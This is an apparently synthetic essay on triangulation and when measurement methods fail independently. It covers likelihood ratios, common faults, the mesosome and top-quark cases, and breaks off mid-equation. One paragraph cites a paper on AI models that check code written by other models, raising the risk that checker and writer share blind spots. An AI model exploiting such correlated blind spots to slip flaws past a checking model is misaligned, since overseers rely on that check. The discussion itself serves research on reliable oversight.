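# Failure independence and its rivals: when are measurement methods diverse enough for triangulation?

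## What does agreement between different methods show?

Triangulation means detecting or measuring the same thing by two or more methods and treating agreement between their results as extra evidence. The name comes from surveying, where a surveyor locates a distant point by sighting it from two known places. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt 1981), the starting point of most later philosophical work on the subject, traces the practice back to Aristotle. Philosophers of science call a result "robust" if it survives a change of method. *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues 2012) gives a stricter definition, under which a result is robust if it stays the same under several derivations that are at least partly independent of one another.

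The usual example of agreement between methods is the French physicist Jean Perrin's 1913 argument that atoms exist, based on thirteen different ways of measuring Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance) that gave similar values. The philosopher Wesley Salmon held that such agreement "would be miraculous if matter were not composed of molecules and atoms" (quoted in Stegenga and Menon 2017, *Robustness and Independent Evidence*). But methods can also agree because they share a mistaken assumption, as Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016) point out in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*. Agreement therefore supports a result only to the extent that the methods could not easily all be wrong together, and an account of triangulation needs a criterion for what makes methods diverse enough for that.

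In the social sciences, the case for triangulation often starts from doubt about the methods. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois advocated using several methods at once when unsure how reliable any of them is. Purists reply that a researcher should choose the single appropriate method and stick with it. *Vindicating methodological triangulation* compares the two policies using tools from voting theory. It finds that a researcher with some doubt about the methods' relative merits is more likely to reach the correct answer by following Du Bois's policy, even when only one of the methods suits the question. This finding supports using several methods, but it doesn't establish how much to believe their answer when they agree.

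### One target, several methods

Kuorikoski and Marchionni note that "triangulation" has no agreed definition. In its broad sense, it means looking at a subject from several sides to understand more of it. A historian of a strike might learn what it cost from the firm's accounts, what the grievances were from interviews with strikers, and what townspeople thought from local newspapers. These findings cannot agree or disagree, because they answer different questions. If the historian instead uses all three sources to find out how many workers walked out on the first day, the answers can match or differ, and a match may be evidence that the number is right.

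That second use, applying several methods to one property or phenomenon, is triangulation in the narrow sense, the only sense discussed from here on. Kuorikoski and Marchionni take the definition from *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), in which the American psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed a table of correlations as a better way to validate tests of individual differences. The narrow definition leaves out several other good uses of varied evidence. A researcher may use a second method only to check that the first is reliable, favour a theory because it explains many unlike facts, or vary the conditions to see whether the phenomenon itself is stable, such as whether a drug works in the old as well as the young. None of these involves inferring that a result is true because different methods agree on it.

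Replication also differs from triangulation. A laboratory that repeats a study by the same procedure can average out chance errors, but it keeps whatever bias the procedure has. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) contrasts the two strategies and notes that studies repeated at different locations may share their biases and so be consistently wrong. Kuorikoski and Marchionni grant that one could triangulate with a single method if its successive runs really shared no bias. For instance, independent and unbiased samples are the best tool for estimating a population's average height, and mixing measuring techniques would only do harm. But they call the condition of no shared bias "a big if", and most methods do not meet it.

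### Artifacts and failures

Suppose a man's bathroom scale reads three kilograms less in March than it did in February because he moved it from a tiled floor to a carpet, and it reads low on soft floors. The three-kilogram drop is an *artifact*, a result that came from the method rather than from his body. The March reading is a *failure*, a wrong result about the method's stated target, which here is his weight. Standing on a soft floor is one *failure mode*, a specific way the scale can come to give a wrong result, and a weak battery would be another.

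If he buys a second scale and puts it on the same carpet, it may well read low too. The two scales would then agree, and both would be wrong. This is a *coincident failure*, and the carpet is the *common fault* behind it. His belt would be a better check because the carpet doesn't affect it. The belt has failure modes of its own, since leather stretches and the belt could close one hole tighter even if his waist hasn't shrunk.

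Whether a method has failed depends on what it is being used to detect. Suppose there was no carpet, but the man has had a stomach upset and wants to know whether he has lost fat. The upset has emptied his gut and dehydrated him, so his weight and waistline have both gone down. The scale measured his weight correctly, but both it and the belt failed as methods of detecting fat loss. Two methods can therefore be a good pair for one question and a poor pair for another.

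In 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, which are very light particles, appeared to travel faster than light. A second group, ICARUS, could test the claim with its own detector, but it used the same neutrino beam from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, uses this case to show that independence can be partial. A fault in the beam could have misled both groups, but a defect in OPERA's detector would not have affected the ICARUS measurement. The official explanation of the anomaly was a defect on OPERA's side.

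Shared faults are not always easy to see in advance. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists thought they had discovered a structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. The biologist Fitz-James observed it with both electron and light microscopes, used several techniques to preserve the samples, and claimed to see it in living bacteria with a special stain. Other researchers purified mesosomes and spent years studying their function. Most scientists now regard the mesosome as an artifact, and Stegenga and Menon attribute this change partly to new ways of preserving bacteria. Whether mesosomes appeared depended on how the sample had been prepared, and changing the microscope does not correct a fault introduced during preparation.

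### The weight of one result, and of two

Some arithmetic shows how much is at stake. Take a method that gives a positive result in 80% of the cases where an effect is real and in 20% of the cases where it is not. Write H for the hypothesis that the effect is real, ¬H for its falsity, and E for a positive result. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

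Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | ¬H) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

The vertical bar means "given". The result is evidence for H if the ratio is above 1, evidence against H if it is below 1, and no evidence either way if it is 1.

The probability that H is true depends on both the likelihood ratio and the *prior*, the probability of H before the result came in. If the prior is 10%, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives new odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. A count gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such hypotheses, 100 are true and 900 are false. The method gives a positive for 80 of the true ones and 180 of the false ones, so 80 of the 260 positives are correct. A single positive from this fairly good method roughly triples the probability of H, but H is still more likely to be false than true.

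Suppose a second method with the same two rates also gives a positive. If its errors are independent of the first method's, it gives a positive for 80% of the 80 true hypotheses, which is 64, and for 20% of the 180 false ones, which is 36. Of the 100 hypotheses that pass both tests, 64 are true, so the probability rises from 31% to 64%. If the second method instead makes exactly the same errors as the first, all 260 hypotheses pass again, 80 of them true, and the probability stays at 31%. Each method is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference in probability comes only from how their errors are related.

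In the favourable case, the two results are *conditionally independent*, meaning that if we knew whether the hypothesis was true, one result would give us no information about the other. If E₁ and E₂ are the two positive results, this condition consists of two equations.

Pr(E₁ & E₂ | H) = Pr(E₁ | H) × Pr(E₂ | H)

Pr(E₁ & E₂ | ¬H) = Pr(E₁ | ¬H) × Pr(E₂ | ¬H)

Philosophers then say that the hypothesis *screens off* the results from each other. When both equations hold, the likelihood ratios multiply, as Stegenga and Menon show. Here 4 × 4 = 16, which turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into 16 to 9, or 64%, matching the count. The second equation determines how often both methods give the same false positive. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that this is the equation that generally fails in real experiments.

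The independence condition has to keep its conditioning. Requiring the results to be independent outright, so that Pr(E₁ & E₂) = Pr(E₁) × Pr(E₂), would rule out even the two methods with unrelated errors. In the same example, each method gives a positive in 260 cases out of 1,000, or 26%. If the results were independent outright, both methods would be positive in 26% of 26% of the cases, which is about 68. The two methods with unrelated errors were both positive in 100. After a positive from the first, the chance of a positive from the second rises from 26% to 38%.

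Methods that track the same truth should agree more often than chance, so nothing is wrong with this pair. Both respond to whether the effect is real, so a positive from one makes a real effect more likely, which in turn makes a positive from the other more likely. Kuorikoski and Marchionni describe the property under study as a common cause of both results. Two methods with these accuracies could get down to 68 only if their errors coincided less often than chance. A coin toss is unconditionally independent of every laboratory instrument, but it is not evidence for anything.

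The idea has still had serious defenders. Claveau describes proposals by John Earman and by Colin Howson and Peter Urbach on which a body of evidence is varied to the extent that learning the other items does not make any one item significantly more likely. But proving from this definition that varied evidence confirms more strongly requires either that the hypothesis entail the evidence, which ignores the further assumptions that any test needs, or an unstated condition about independence given the hypothesis.

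Schupbach raises a separate objection, based on scientific practice. Brownian motion is the constant jiggling of small particles in a fluid, and scientists treated its appearance in water and in ethanol as two different findings that together supported the molecular explanation. But the two experiments shared nearly everything except the fluid, including the kind of particle, the way of suspending it and the lighting, and any of these might have affected the outcome. Seeing the motion in water therefore made seeing it in ethanol more probable. A criterion of outright independence would disqualify this pair of findings, although they contributed to the case for molecules.

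### Four accounts of diversity

Conditional independence is a property researchers want their results to have, but the definition doesn't specify which features of the methods would produce it, or whether good triangulation needs it in full. There are four competing criteria for when methods are diverse enough. *Assumption independence* requires the methods to rely on different background assumptions, so that a false assumption in one method doesn't undermine the other. *Failure independence* requires that one method's failure not change the probability that another fails. *Confirmational independence* requires that a result support the hypothesis equally whether or not the researcher already knows the other result. *Explanatory independence* requires each added method to rule out a rival explanation of the agreement that the earlier methods left open.

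The last of these names is only a convenient label for Schupbach's proposal; he writes of "explanatorily discriminating" means of detection. He offers the proposal as a replacement for criteria based on probabilistic independence. Kuorikoski and Marchionni think no replacement is needed, because they hold that methods that share no errors or biases are also confirmationally independent. The debate continues in Harris's *Robustness Reexamined* (2025), which discusses the limits of Schupbach's account for results from models.

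Wimsatt stated failure independence in terms of the different methods' probability of failure, but philosophers mostly know the condition as "reliability independence". Kuorikoski and Marchionni take that term from Schupbach's *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, though Claveau had already used it in 2013 for an idea he credits to Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. The two terms do not always mean quite the same thing. In Claveau's model, reliability is a lasting property of a source, and an unreliable source can still give the right answer by luck, whereas a failure, as defined above, is a wrong result in a particular case.

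The term "failure independence" appears in work on software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies it to generative AI models that write, defend and test programs. The concern is that the model checking the code will miss the same flaws that the model writing it tends to produce. Failures in this setting can be counted, and the paper proposes measuring independence by a coincident-failure ratio, estimated on cases with known flaws.

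## Is it enough that the methods rest on different assumptions?

An assumption of a method is anything that has to be true for the method to give the right answer. One assumption behind using the bathroom scale is that the floor is hard, and one behind using the belt is that leather doesn't stretch. Assumption independence, the simplest of the four criteria, requires only that the methods' assumptions differ. In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) makes it part of his definition of robustness, which requires evidence from several techniques "with independent background assumptions".

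### Independent lies

The best-known slogan for this idea comes from population biology. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins argued that every mathematical model of nature contains artificial simplifications, so we can always doubt whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to similar results, he wrote, then "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) takes this line as the starting point for a long criticism.

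Her main example is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and their prey. With V for the number of prey and P for the number of predators, it consists of two equations:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a their attack rate, and b their efficiency in turning eaten prey into new predators. The populations are in balance when both right-hand sides are zero, at P = r/a and V = m/(ab). A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the balance point falls for predators and rises for prey. A farmer who sprays both aphids and ladybirds can therefore end up with more aphids. Biologists call this the Volterra principle.

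At least one of the model's assumptions is false. It assumes that each predator's catch, aV, is proportional to the number of prey, but ladybirds get full. The farmer could ignore the result if it depended on this assumption, but models with other simplifications produce the same result, including simulations that follow individual animals instead of whole populations.

Orzack and Sober objected in 1993 that models with contrary assumptions are not logically independent. Two statements are logically independent if neither the truth nor the falsity of one determines whether the other is true. A model in which a predator's catch rises in a straight line contradicts a model in which the catch levels off, so if one is true of the ladybirds, the other is false.

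The objection is correct, but triangulation doesn't need this kind of independence. It needs one assumption to be able to fail while the other holds, and contrary assumptions allow that. The assumption that the catch rises in a straight line can be false while the assumption that it levels off is true. A bigger difficulty for Levins is that modellers usually know both assumptions to be false. When a false assumption makes one measuring method fail, a second method with true assumptions can still give the right answer, but there may be no such model among Levins's.

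In 2010 Kuorikoski, Marchionni and Aki Lehtinen defended Levins with an argument about probabilities. It concerned *tractability assumptions*, which modellers include only to make the mathematics manageable. They argued that if a modeller has no reason to think that two such assumptions would cause the same error, agreement between the models should raise confidence that the result comes from their shared biological core.

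Harris replies that models differ from measuring instruments. If several scales from different manufacturers all show the same weight, the person's real weight explains the match, because it causes every reading. But aphids in a field don't cause a theorem, so even if the theorem is true of them, that doesn't explain why the models agree.

She also denies that the models' results are conditionally independent. Even if a farmer already knows that spraying increases aphids, learning that one model yields this result gives him a reason to expect it from a second model with the same core. Harris considers fixing this by also taking as given that the effect depends on the core in real populations. That removes the difficulty about the core, but most models share some tractability assumptions too. And if at most one of two contrary assumptions describes real ladybirds adequately, getting the result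 with one is some reason to expect that the other won't give it. This last point is a probabilistic version of Orzack and Sober's logical complaint.

Harris concludes that in most cases, if not all, appeals to probabilistic independence can't justify trust in models that agree. Her argument shows that a modeller can't establish independence just by pointing out that the models make different simplifications. Agreement between models can still add some support when their results are partly dependent.

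### What different assumptions protect against

Measurement methods are better placed than models because the thing under study helps to cause their results. The sociologist Harry Collins doubted that even this was enough, arguing that experimenters can tell whether a technique is working only by seeing whether it produces the data they expect, so their reasoning is circular. Culp (1995), in *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry*, grants that theory shapes how scientists interpret raw data, but holds that they can break this circle by using several techniques that depend on different theories. She requires that the result should not depend on any shared theoretical presupposition, even one that the whole scientific community accepts.

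*Strategies to improve the reliability of a theory* (Nederbragt, 2003) describes an incident from one of its cases, which concerns DNA sequencing techniques. Sutcliffe and Gilbert had worked out the DNA sequence of a gene for penicillinase, and their colleague Knowles knew the order of the amino acids in the penicillinase protein. When they compared the two sequences, they at first used the protein to check the DNA, but soon they were also using the DNA to correct a few errors in the protein sequence. Protein sequencing and DNA sequencing rely on very different chemistry, so it is hard to think of one mistake that could have made the two sequences fit.

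Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, distinguishes the *strength* of evidence from the *security* of a claim to have evidence. Strength is how strongly the data point to a hypothesis. Security is how well the claim would survive the failure of an auxiliary assumption, such as one about the instrument or the sample. Staley argues that using methods that rest on different assumptions can make the claim more secure, but leaves open whether it makes the evidence stronger.

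Suppose each of two tests depends on one assumption, and each assumption has a 90% chance of being true. If the tests share the assumption, there is a 90% chance that both are sound and a 10% chance that neither is. If they depend on different assumptions that are probabilistically independent, the chance that neither is sound drops to 1% (10% of 10%), but the chance that both are sound also drops, to 81%. Staley makes the same point without numbers. Combining two tests into a single strong claim requires all the assumptions of both to be true, so varied assumptions protect against having no evidence, but not against overstating how much there is.

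Staley's example is the search for the top quark at Fermilab. In 1994 the CDF collaboration announced the first evidence for this particle, which almost always decays into a W boson and a b quark. The physicists had three algorithms for recognising b quarks by the short distance they travel before decaying. All three used data from the same detector, but each made some assumptions of its own, for example about the geometry of particle tracks or the sample of collisions used for calibration. The collaboration based its official claim on one algorithm, jet vertexing, and used the others as a check. Jet vertexing picked out six events, five of which were also picked out by at least one of the other algorithms.

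The physicists also checked how often the algorithms made the same mistake. In a control sample, they measured how often jet vertexing wrongly reported a b quark and found that about 20% of these mistakes were repeated by at least one other algorithm. If all six events had been mistakes, the other algorithms should have confirmed about one of them, and the chance of their confirming five or more would have been only about 1 in 600. The different assumptions gave the physicists a reason to expect few coincident failures, but their argument depends on having counted them.

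Some members of the collaboration worried that colleagues had tuned the rules for selecting events to find more of them. They agreed to publish anyway, partly because the masses calculated for the candidate events clustered around one value, which biased selection would not easily produce. For them, the cluster was back-up evidence that would still have given some support for the top quark if the official argument had failed.

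### The mesosome

The mesosome is a harder test for the criterion, because varied methods agreed, wrongly, that bacteria contain this structure. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, describes it as a bag-shaped membrane structure that electron microscopists first saw in gram-positive bacteria. They normally prepared a bacterium by fixing it with a chemical such as osmium tetroxide, removing its water and cutting it into very thin slices. In these slices they often saw mesosomes touching the cell's DNA. One proposal was that mesosomes held the two copies of the DNA and drew them apart when the cell divided.

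For about fifteen years, microscopists prepared their specimens in various ways and took the pictures as evidence that mesosomes exist. Around 1967, the Dutch biologist Nanne Nanninga began using freeze-fracture, which involves freezing the cell, breaking it open and making a replica of the broken surface. Freezing holds the cell's contents in place without a chemical fixative. Nanninga recalls in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* that mesosomes were missing from cells he had only frozen and fractured, but reappeared when he treated cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them. Only the chemical treatment had changed, which suggested that the chemical produced the mesosomes.

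Conference audiences reacted with disbelief and sometimes open hostility, and Nanninga ended his 1971 paper with only a mild warning about chemically fixed material. Meanwhile, biochemists looked for an activity specific to mesosomes and didn't find one. According to Hudson's *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (2003), microbiologists withdrew the discovery in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

Similar structures still appear in bacteria damaged by antibacterial substances. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports them in cells exposed to one such substance, and hardly any in untreated cells. A micrograph showing these structures may therefore be accurate for damaged bacteria even if it is misleading about healthy ones.

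Philosophers and historians disagree about what the episode shows. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness had failed as a criterion for telling real structures from artifacts. Varied preparations had supported the mesosome for years, and in his view the microscopists did not use robustness to decide between conflicting observations. Culp replies in *Defending Robustness* that a fuller reading of the research papers shows that the more robust body of data supported the sceptics, and that the microscopists did use robustness to reject the mesosome. According to Nederbragt, she argues that chemical fixation methods were theoretically less independent of one another than the methods that counted against the mesosome.

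Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects both Culp's account and her confidence in robustness. He thinks microbiologists settled whether mesosomes were real by asking which procedures were reliable, an approach he calls "reliable process reasoning". Nederbragt replies that the papers Hudson discusses were all written after doubts had arisen. Microscopists had no reason to reassess their methods until the absence of mesosomes in frozen cells made them suspect an artifact.

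Culp better explains why most of the early agreement was weak evidence, since the varied preparations all assumed that chemicals left the membranes unchanged. But a microscopist in 1960 could have listed many differences between those preparations, and the freezing experiments later showed which similarity mattered. Shared chemical fixation also doesn't explain all of the agreement, because Fitz-James claimed to have seen mesosomes in living bacteria too.

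### Where assumptions and failures come apart

A defender of assumption independence could reply that the preparations in the mesosome case weren't really independent. Three invented cases test the criterion more directly.

Methods that rest on different assumptions can still fail for the same reason. Suppose a fishery manager wants to know whether a lake has fewer trout than last year. She sets nets near the shore, which assumes that trout are spread through the lake as they were last year. She also records the hourly catch of anglers who fish from boats at every depth, which assumes that trout are as hungry as they were last year. Either assumption could be false while the other is true. Both methods indicate that the number of trout has halved, but it hasn't changed. The week was unusually hot, so the trout moved to deep, cool water and almost stopped feeding, which made both assumptions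 false.

In the calculation about security, the risk of two worthless tests fell to 1% only because the truth of one assumption was independent of the truth of the other. If hot weather is the only thing that can make either of the manager's assumptions false, and one year in ten is hot, both methods fail in the same years, so the risk stays at 10% even though the assumptions differ.

A defender could say that both methods did share the assumption that the weather was normal. But anyone who knows about a common fault can describe it as a shared assumption. If "nothing makes both methods fail together" counts as an assumption, then asking for methods that don't share it means asking for failure independence, which the manager can't check by comparing the assumptions she wrote down beforehand.

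In the second case, the manager wants to know how many trout the lake holds. She estimates the number of trout per hectare with nets and again with an echo sounder, then multiplies both estimates by the lake's area, which she takes from the same map. The map is accurate. On a strict reading of Culp's requirement, the two totals would be more diverse if one of them used an old sketch of the lake instead, but that would only make that total less accurate. A shared assumption can make methods fail together only if it is false. The manager can't be certain the map is accurate, so sharing it carries a risk, but the risk is only as large as the chance that the map is wrong.

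In the third case, a method fails even though all its stated assumptions are true. The manager's nets reach only a few spots, so she will sometimes catch very few trout by bad luck, even when they are spread normally. Staley imagines a more extreme version with two particle detectors that work on different physical principles. The second is so noisy that it signals half the time when there is no particle. Even if a physicist knew this noise rate exactly, so that no assumption about the detector was false, the detector would still give false signals just as often.

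Staley concludes that a match between the two detectors has no evidential value. This fits his view that a result supports a claim only if the result would be very improbable were the claim false. But his conclusion is too strong if evidence is measured by likelihood ratios. If the noisy detector always signals when a particle is there, its likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2, so its signal is weak evidence of a particle.

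Bad luck of this kind rarely affects two methods at once. But suppose the manager's assistant drops a zero from both totals while typing up the results. The totals are then ten times too small, and they agree. All the assumptions about trout, nets and sound waves are true, and nobody would have thought to list accurate typing among them.

### Counting assumptions

Comparing methods by their assumptions also requires deciding what counts as one assumption. "Chemical fixation leaves membranes intact" could be a single assumption that all the early mesosome studies shared. It could also be a separate assumption for each chemical, concentration and temperature, in which case the studies had much less in common, even though their pictures are the same. Stegenga's "individuation problem" is the difficulty of saying what makes techniques distinct. He also cites the philosopher William Bechtel's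 observation that scientists often calibrate a new technique against an old one, and argues that agreement between the two then isn't independent.

Counting shared assumptions would mislead even if everyone agreed on what counts as one assumption. Two methods that share ten well-established assumptions may be safer than two that share a single doubtful one. Staley suggests asking how strong the evidence for an assumption is, and how much it would weaken the conclusion if the assumption were false. Those are sensible questions, but a researcher who uses the answers to weight assumptions is already estimating how likely the methods are to fail, not just counting.

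A list may also leave out the assumption that matters. In another of Staley's invented cases, physicists compare two different detectors but forget about the shield that both sit behind, which is supposed to keep out unwanted particles. An unsuspected kind of particle gets through and sets off both detectors.

Experimenters sometimes assume that visible differences between methods are enough. In *Two Senses of Experimental Robustness*, Karaca discusses a 1967 measurement of how often kaons, a type of short-lived particle, decay into a positron and a neutrino. The physicists calculated the rate by two methods with very different rules for selecting data, got 2.0 and 2.2 decays per 100,000, and averaged them. According to Karaca, they claimed robustness without demonstrating it, because they didn't analyse how far the two methods were correlated. The result may well have been right, but the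 different selection rules could not show that the methods' errors were unrelated.

### Inspecting assumptions before anything fails

The defender's best reply is that researchers can inspect assumptions before they have observed any failures. To count coincident failures, as the CDF physicists did, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. A new method has no record of failures. Microscopists in 1960 had no bacteria they knew to be free of mesosomes, but they could still have asked what all their preparations had in common.

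Nederbragt, a pathologist, gives the example of an experiment to find out whether *E. coli* from infected cows could enter udder cells grown in a dish. Researchers put the bacteria on the cells, used antibiotics to kill those still outside, then broke the cells open and counted the living bacteria that came out. This method assumes that the antibiotics killed all the bacteria outside. Nederbragt points out that the cells might produce an enzyme that destroys the antibiotics near their surface. Bacteria clinging to the outside would then survive, and the researchers would count them as having entered the cells.

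Once a researcher has spotted this assumption, she can choose a second method that doesn't rely on it. Repeating the experiment with a different antibiotic would leave most of the assumptions in place, but finding bacteria inside the cells with an electron microscope would not depend on antibiotics. She can tell that the microscope is the better check without knowing whether such an enzyme exists or having seen the count go wrong.

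Biologists had been choosing methods in this way for decades. Nederbragt collected 18 publications on bacteria entering cultured cells, dating from 1916 to 1982, and most of them used at least two kinds of method. In a 1979 study, researchers stained the bacteria and looked at them under a light microscope, then used fluorescent antibodies and antibiotic killing to validate what they saw. Nederbragt chose the publications to show how experimenters defend their conclusions, so they aren't evidence of how common the practice was. They also don't show that the varied methods failed together less often.

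Comparing assumptions can therefore stand in for comparing failures, but it is more reliable for rejecting a pair of methods than for approving one. If both methods need a doubtful assumption, that is a good reason to look for another method. But even when the lists show no such assumption, a hot week or a careless typist can make both methods wrong. Epidemiologists who triangulate ask for methods with unrelated biases, which is closer to what matters.

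## What does it mean for methods to fail independently?

Methods fail independently when the failure of one doesn't change the probability that another fails, whatever assumptions lie behind the failures. Schupbach quotes Wimsatt's wording of this condition from a 1994 paper: "that the probability of failure of the different means of access should be independent". Two scales on the same carpet don't meet it, because finding that one reads low is a reason to doubt the other.

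### The probability that every method fails

In his 1981 paper, Wimsatt compares two ways of reaching a conclusion. One is a chain of steps, such as a long proof, in which every step has to be right. If each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a chain of n steps is sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 10% risk at each step, ten steps all come out right only about 35% of the time. The alternative is to reach the conclusion by several routes, any one of which would be enough. The conclusion then loses all its support only if every route fails. If n routes fail independently with probability p each, the probability of that is

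p × p × … × p = pⁿ

If three routes fail independently and each has a 10% chance of failing, all three will fail in one case in a thousand. Each added route lowers that risk further, because it has some chance of succeeding. Engineers use the same principle to build reliable machines from unreliable parts, and Wimsatt also finds it in juries and the Apollo moon flights.

The calculation helps answer an objection from Hudson, who argues that a researcher with one reliable method doesn't need the others, and that a researcher with none gains nothing by adding more bad ones. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that this is false as long as reliability comes in degrees and the methods are at least roughly independent. For example, a poor method might give a positive result in 60% of the cases where an effect is real and in 40% of the cases where it isn't. Its likelihood ratio is only 1.5, but if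 ten such methods with independent errors all give a positive, their combined ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Hudson's objection holds only for methods that are no better than a coin toss, because each has a ratio of 1 and so leaves the combined ratio unchanged.

### What the calculation leaves out

The figure pⁿ is the chance, before any results are in, that all the methods will fail. This can be very different from what a researcher whose methods have already agreed wants to know, which is the chance that the agreed result is wrong. Two of the 80%/20% methods both give a false positive for 4% of false hypotheses (20% of 20%). But in the earlier count of 1,000 hypotheses, 36 of the 100 that passed both tests were false, so the agreed result was wrong 36% of the time. This is much higher than 4% because it also depends on the prior, which pⁿ leaves out. Only one hypothesis in ten was true, so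 there were many false ones that could pass both tests.

The calculation also leaves out whether methods that fail would give the same wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question they must, because there is only one wrong answer. But suppose a biologist uses the chemistry of a trout's ear bones and its genes to find out which of ten lakes it came from, and each method names the right lake 80% of the time. If the methods fail independently, both fail in 4% of cases. If a failing method is equally likely to name any of the nine wrong lakes, two failing methods name the same one a ninth of the time, so they agree on a wrong lake in about 0.4% of cases. They agree on the right lake in 64% of cases, so when they agree, they are wrong less than 1% of the time.

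Now suppose each lake has a near twin, with similar water and closely related fish, and a method that fails always gives the twin as its answer. The failures are still independent, but two methods that both fail now always agree, and almost 6% of all agreements are wrong. So even when failures are independent, the value of agreement depends on how many wrong answers are possible and whether failing methods tend to give the same one.

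### A small common fault

If the failures aren't independent, pⁿ is the wrong number. Wimsatt recognised this, and his main example is a dispute about group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour whole groups of organisms as well as individuals. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models, almost all of which implied that group selection would seldom matter. Yet in his own experiments with flour beetles, group selection could overpower individual selection acting in the opposite direction. Wade found five unrealistic assumptions common among the models. Each counted against group selection, and every model made at least three of them. Wimsatt suspects that the modellers shared a habit of thinking of a group as nothing more than a collection of individuals. He doesn't blame prejudice, because some of them were sympathetic to group selection.

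Even a rare common fault can do a lot of damage. Take the 80%/20% methods again, and suppose that in 5% of studies something makes every method give a positive result, whether or not the effect is real. In the other 95%, the methods' errors are independent. The probability that n methods all give a positive is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8ⁿ if the effect is real

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ if it is not

Dividing the upper line by the lower one gives the likelihood ratio. The table compares this ratio with the one for full independence and gives the probability that the effect is real if the prior is 10%.

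| Agreeing positives | Ratio, full independence | Probability | Ratio, 5% common fault | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 31% | 3.4 | 27% |
| 2 | 16 | 64% | 7.5 | 45% |
| 3 | 64 | 88% | 9.3 | 51% |
| 4 | 256 | 97% | 8.5 | 49% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 99% | 7.2 | 44% |

Five agreeing methods make the effect almost certain if they are fully independent. With the common fault, the evidence is strongest after three positive results, and the fourth and fifth weaken it.

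The ratio stops rising because the lower line can't fall below 0.05. If the effect isn't real, three sound methods all give a false positive in fewer than 1% of studies, so most unanimous positives already come from the fault. Adding methods makes chance agreement between sound methods even rarer, but doesn't make the fault less likely.

The ratio then falls because the upper line keeps shrinking. A sound method misses one real effect in five, so five sound methods all detect a real effect only 33% of the time, whereas methods with the fault never miss one. A longer unbroken run of positives is therefore more likely to come from the fault, and a result that comes from the fault carries no information about the effect. After ten positives the ratio is 3.0, lower than after a single positive. If the sound methods never missed a real effect, the ratio wouldn't fall, but it still couldn't rise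 above 1/0.05, or 20.

A dissenting result can therefore strengthen the evidence. If four methods give a positive and the fifth a negative, the fault can't be present, since it would have made all five positive. The errors are then independent, and the likelihood ratio is 64, about nine times as high as for five positives.

This also means that she may do better to look for common faults than to add methods. At a fault rate of 5%, the ratio never exceeds 9.3, however many methods agree. If she reduces the rate to 1%, two agreeing methods give a ratio of 13.

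### Too good to be true

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) finds the same rise and fall in several settings. In the simplest, an archaeologist wants to know whether a Roman-era pot dug up in Britain was made there or in Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element, and those pots test positive 90% of the time, wherever they were made. If both origins are equally likely before testing, the probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive tests. With further positives it falls towards 50%, because a long run of them makes it more likely that the pot came from a workshop that added the element.

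Gunn and colleagues' next example is an identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a line of people. Based on experiments with simulated crimes, they assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also suppose that 1% of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that each witness in a biased parade picks him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, unanimous identifications can never raise the probability of guilt to 95%, and each one after the third lowers it.

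Gunn and colleagues think this gives a statistical basis to a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which had 23 judges for ordinary capital offences, acquitted a defendant if every judge found him guilty. Their model supports such a rule, although they admit that judges who talk to one another don't reach independent verdicts. The Talmud passage they quote instead bases the rule on the court's duty to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

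The fall in confidence depends on how complete the fault is. Gunn and colleagues assume that a biased parade misleads every witness, but note that the police might run it properly for some and not for others. They also consider a fault that makes the test on the pot much less accurate but not worthless. Confidence then dips as the fault becomes more likely, but eventually climbs towards certainty, because enough poor tests can together provide strong evidence. The fourth agreeing method therefore doesn't always reduce confidence, but it may help less than the first did.

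Their last example concerns computer security, where programs often need to check that a very large number is prime. In each round of a standard test, a number that isn't prime has at most a one-in-four chance of passing, so the chance that it passes 64 rounds is at most (1/4)⁶⁴, or 1 in 2¹²⁸. This is pⁿ with p = 1/4. But a stray memory error can alter the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of such an error at about 2.6 in ten trillion over a month. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the risk from the test itself, and running more rounds doesn't reduce it.

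### Why different processes should fail separately

These calculations take the fault rate as given. Kuorikoski and Marchionni explain why researchers can sometimes expect it to be low. They treat measurement as a causal process, in which the property under study produces the data and other causes disturb them. If T is the true value, and X₁ and X₂ are the results of two methods, then

X₁ = T + e₁

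X₂ = T + e₂

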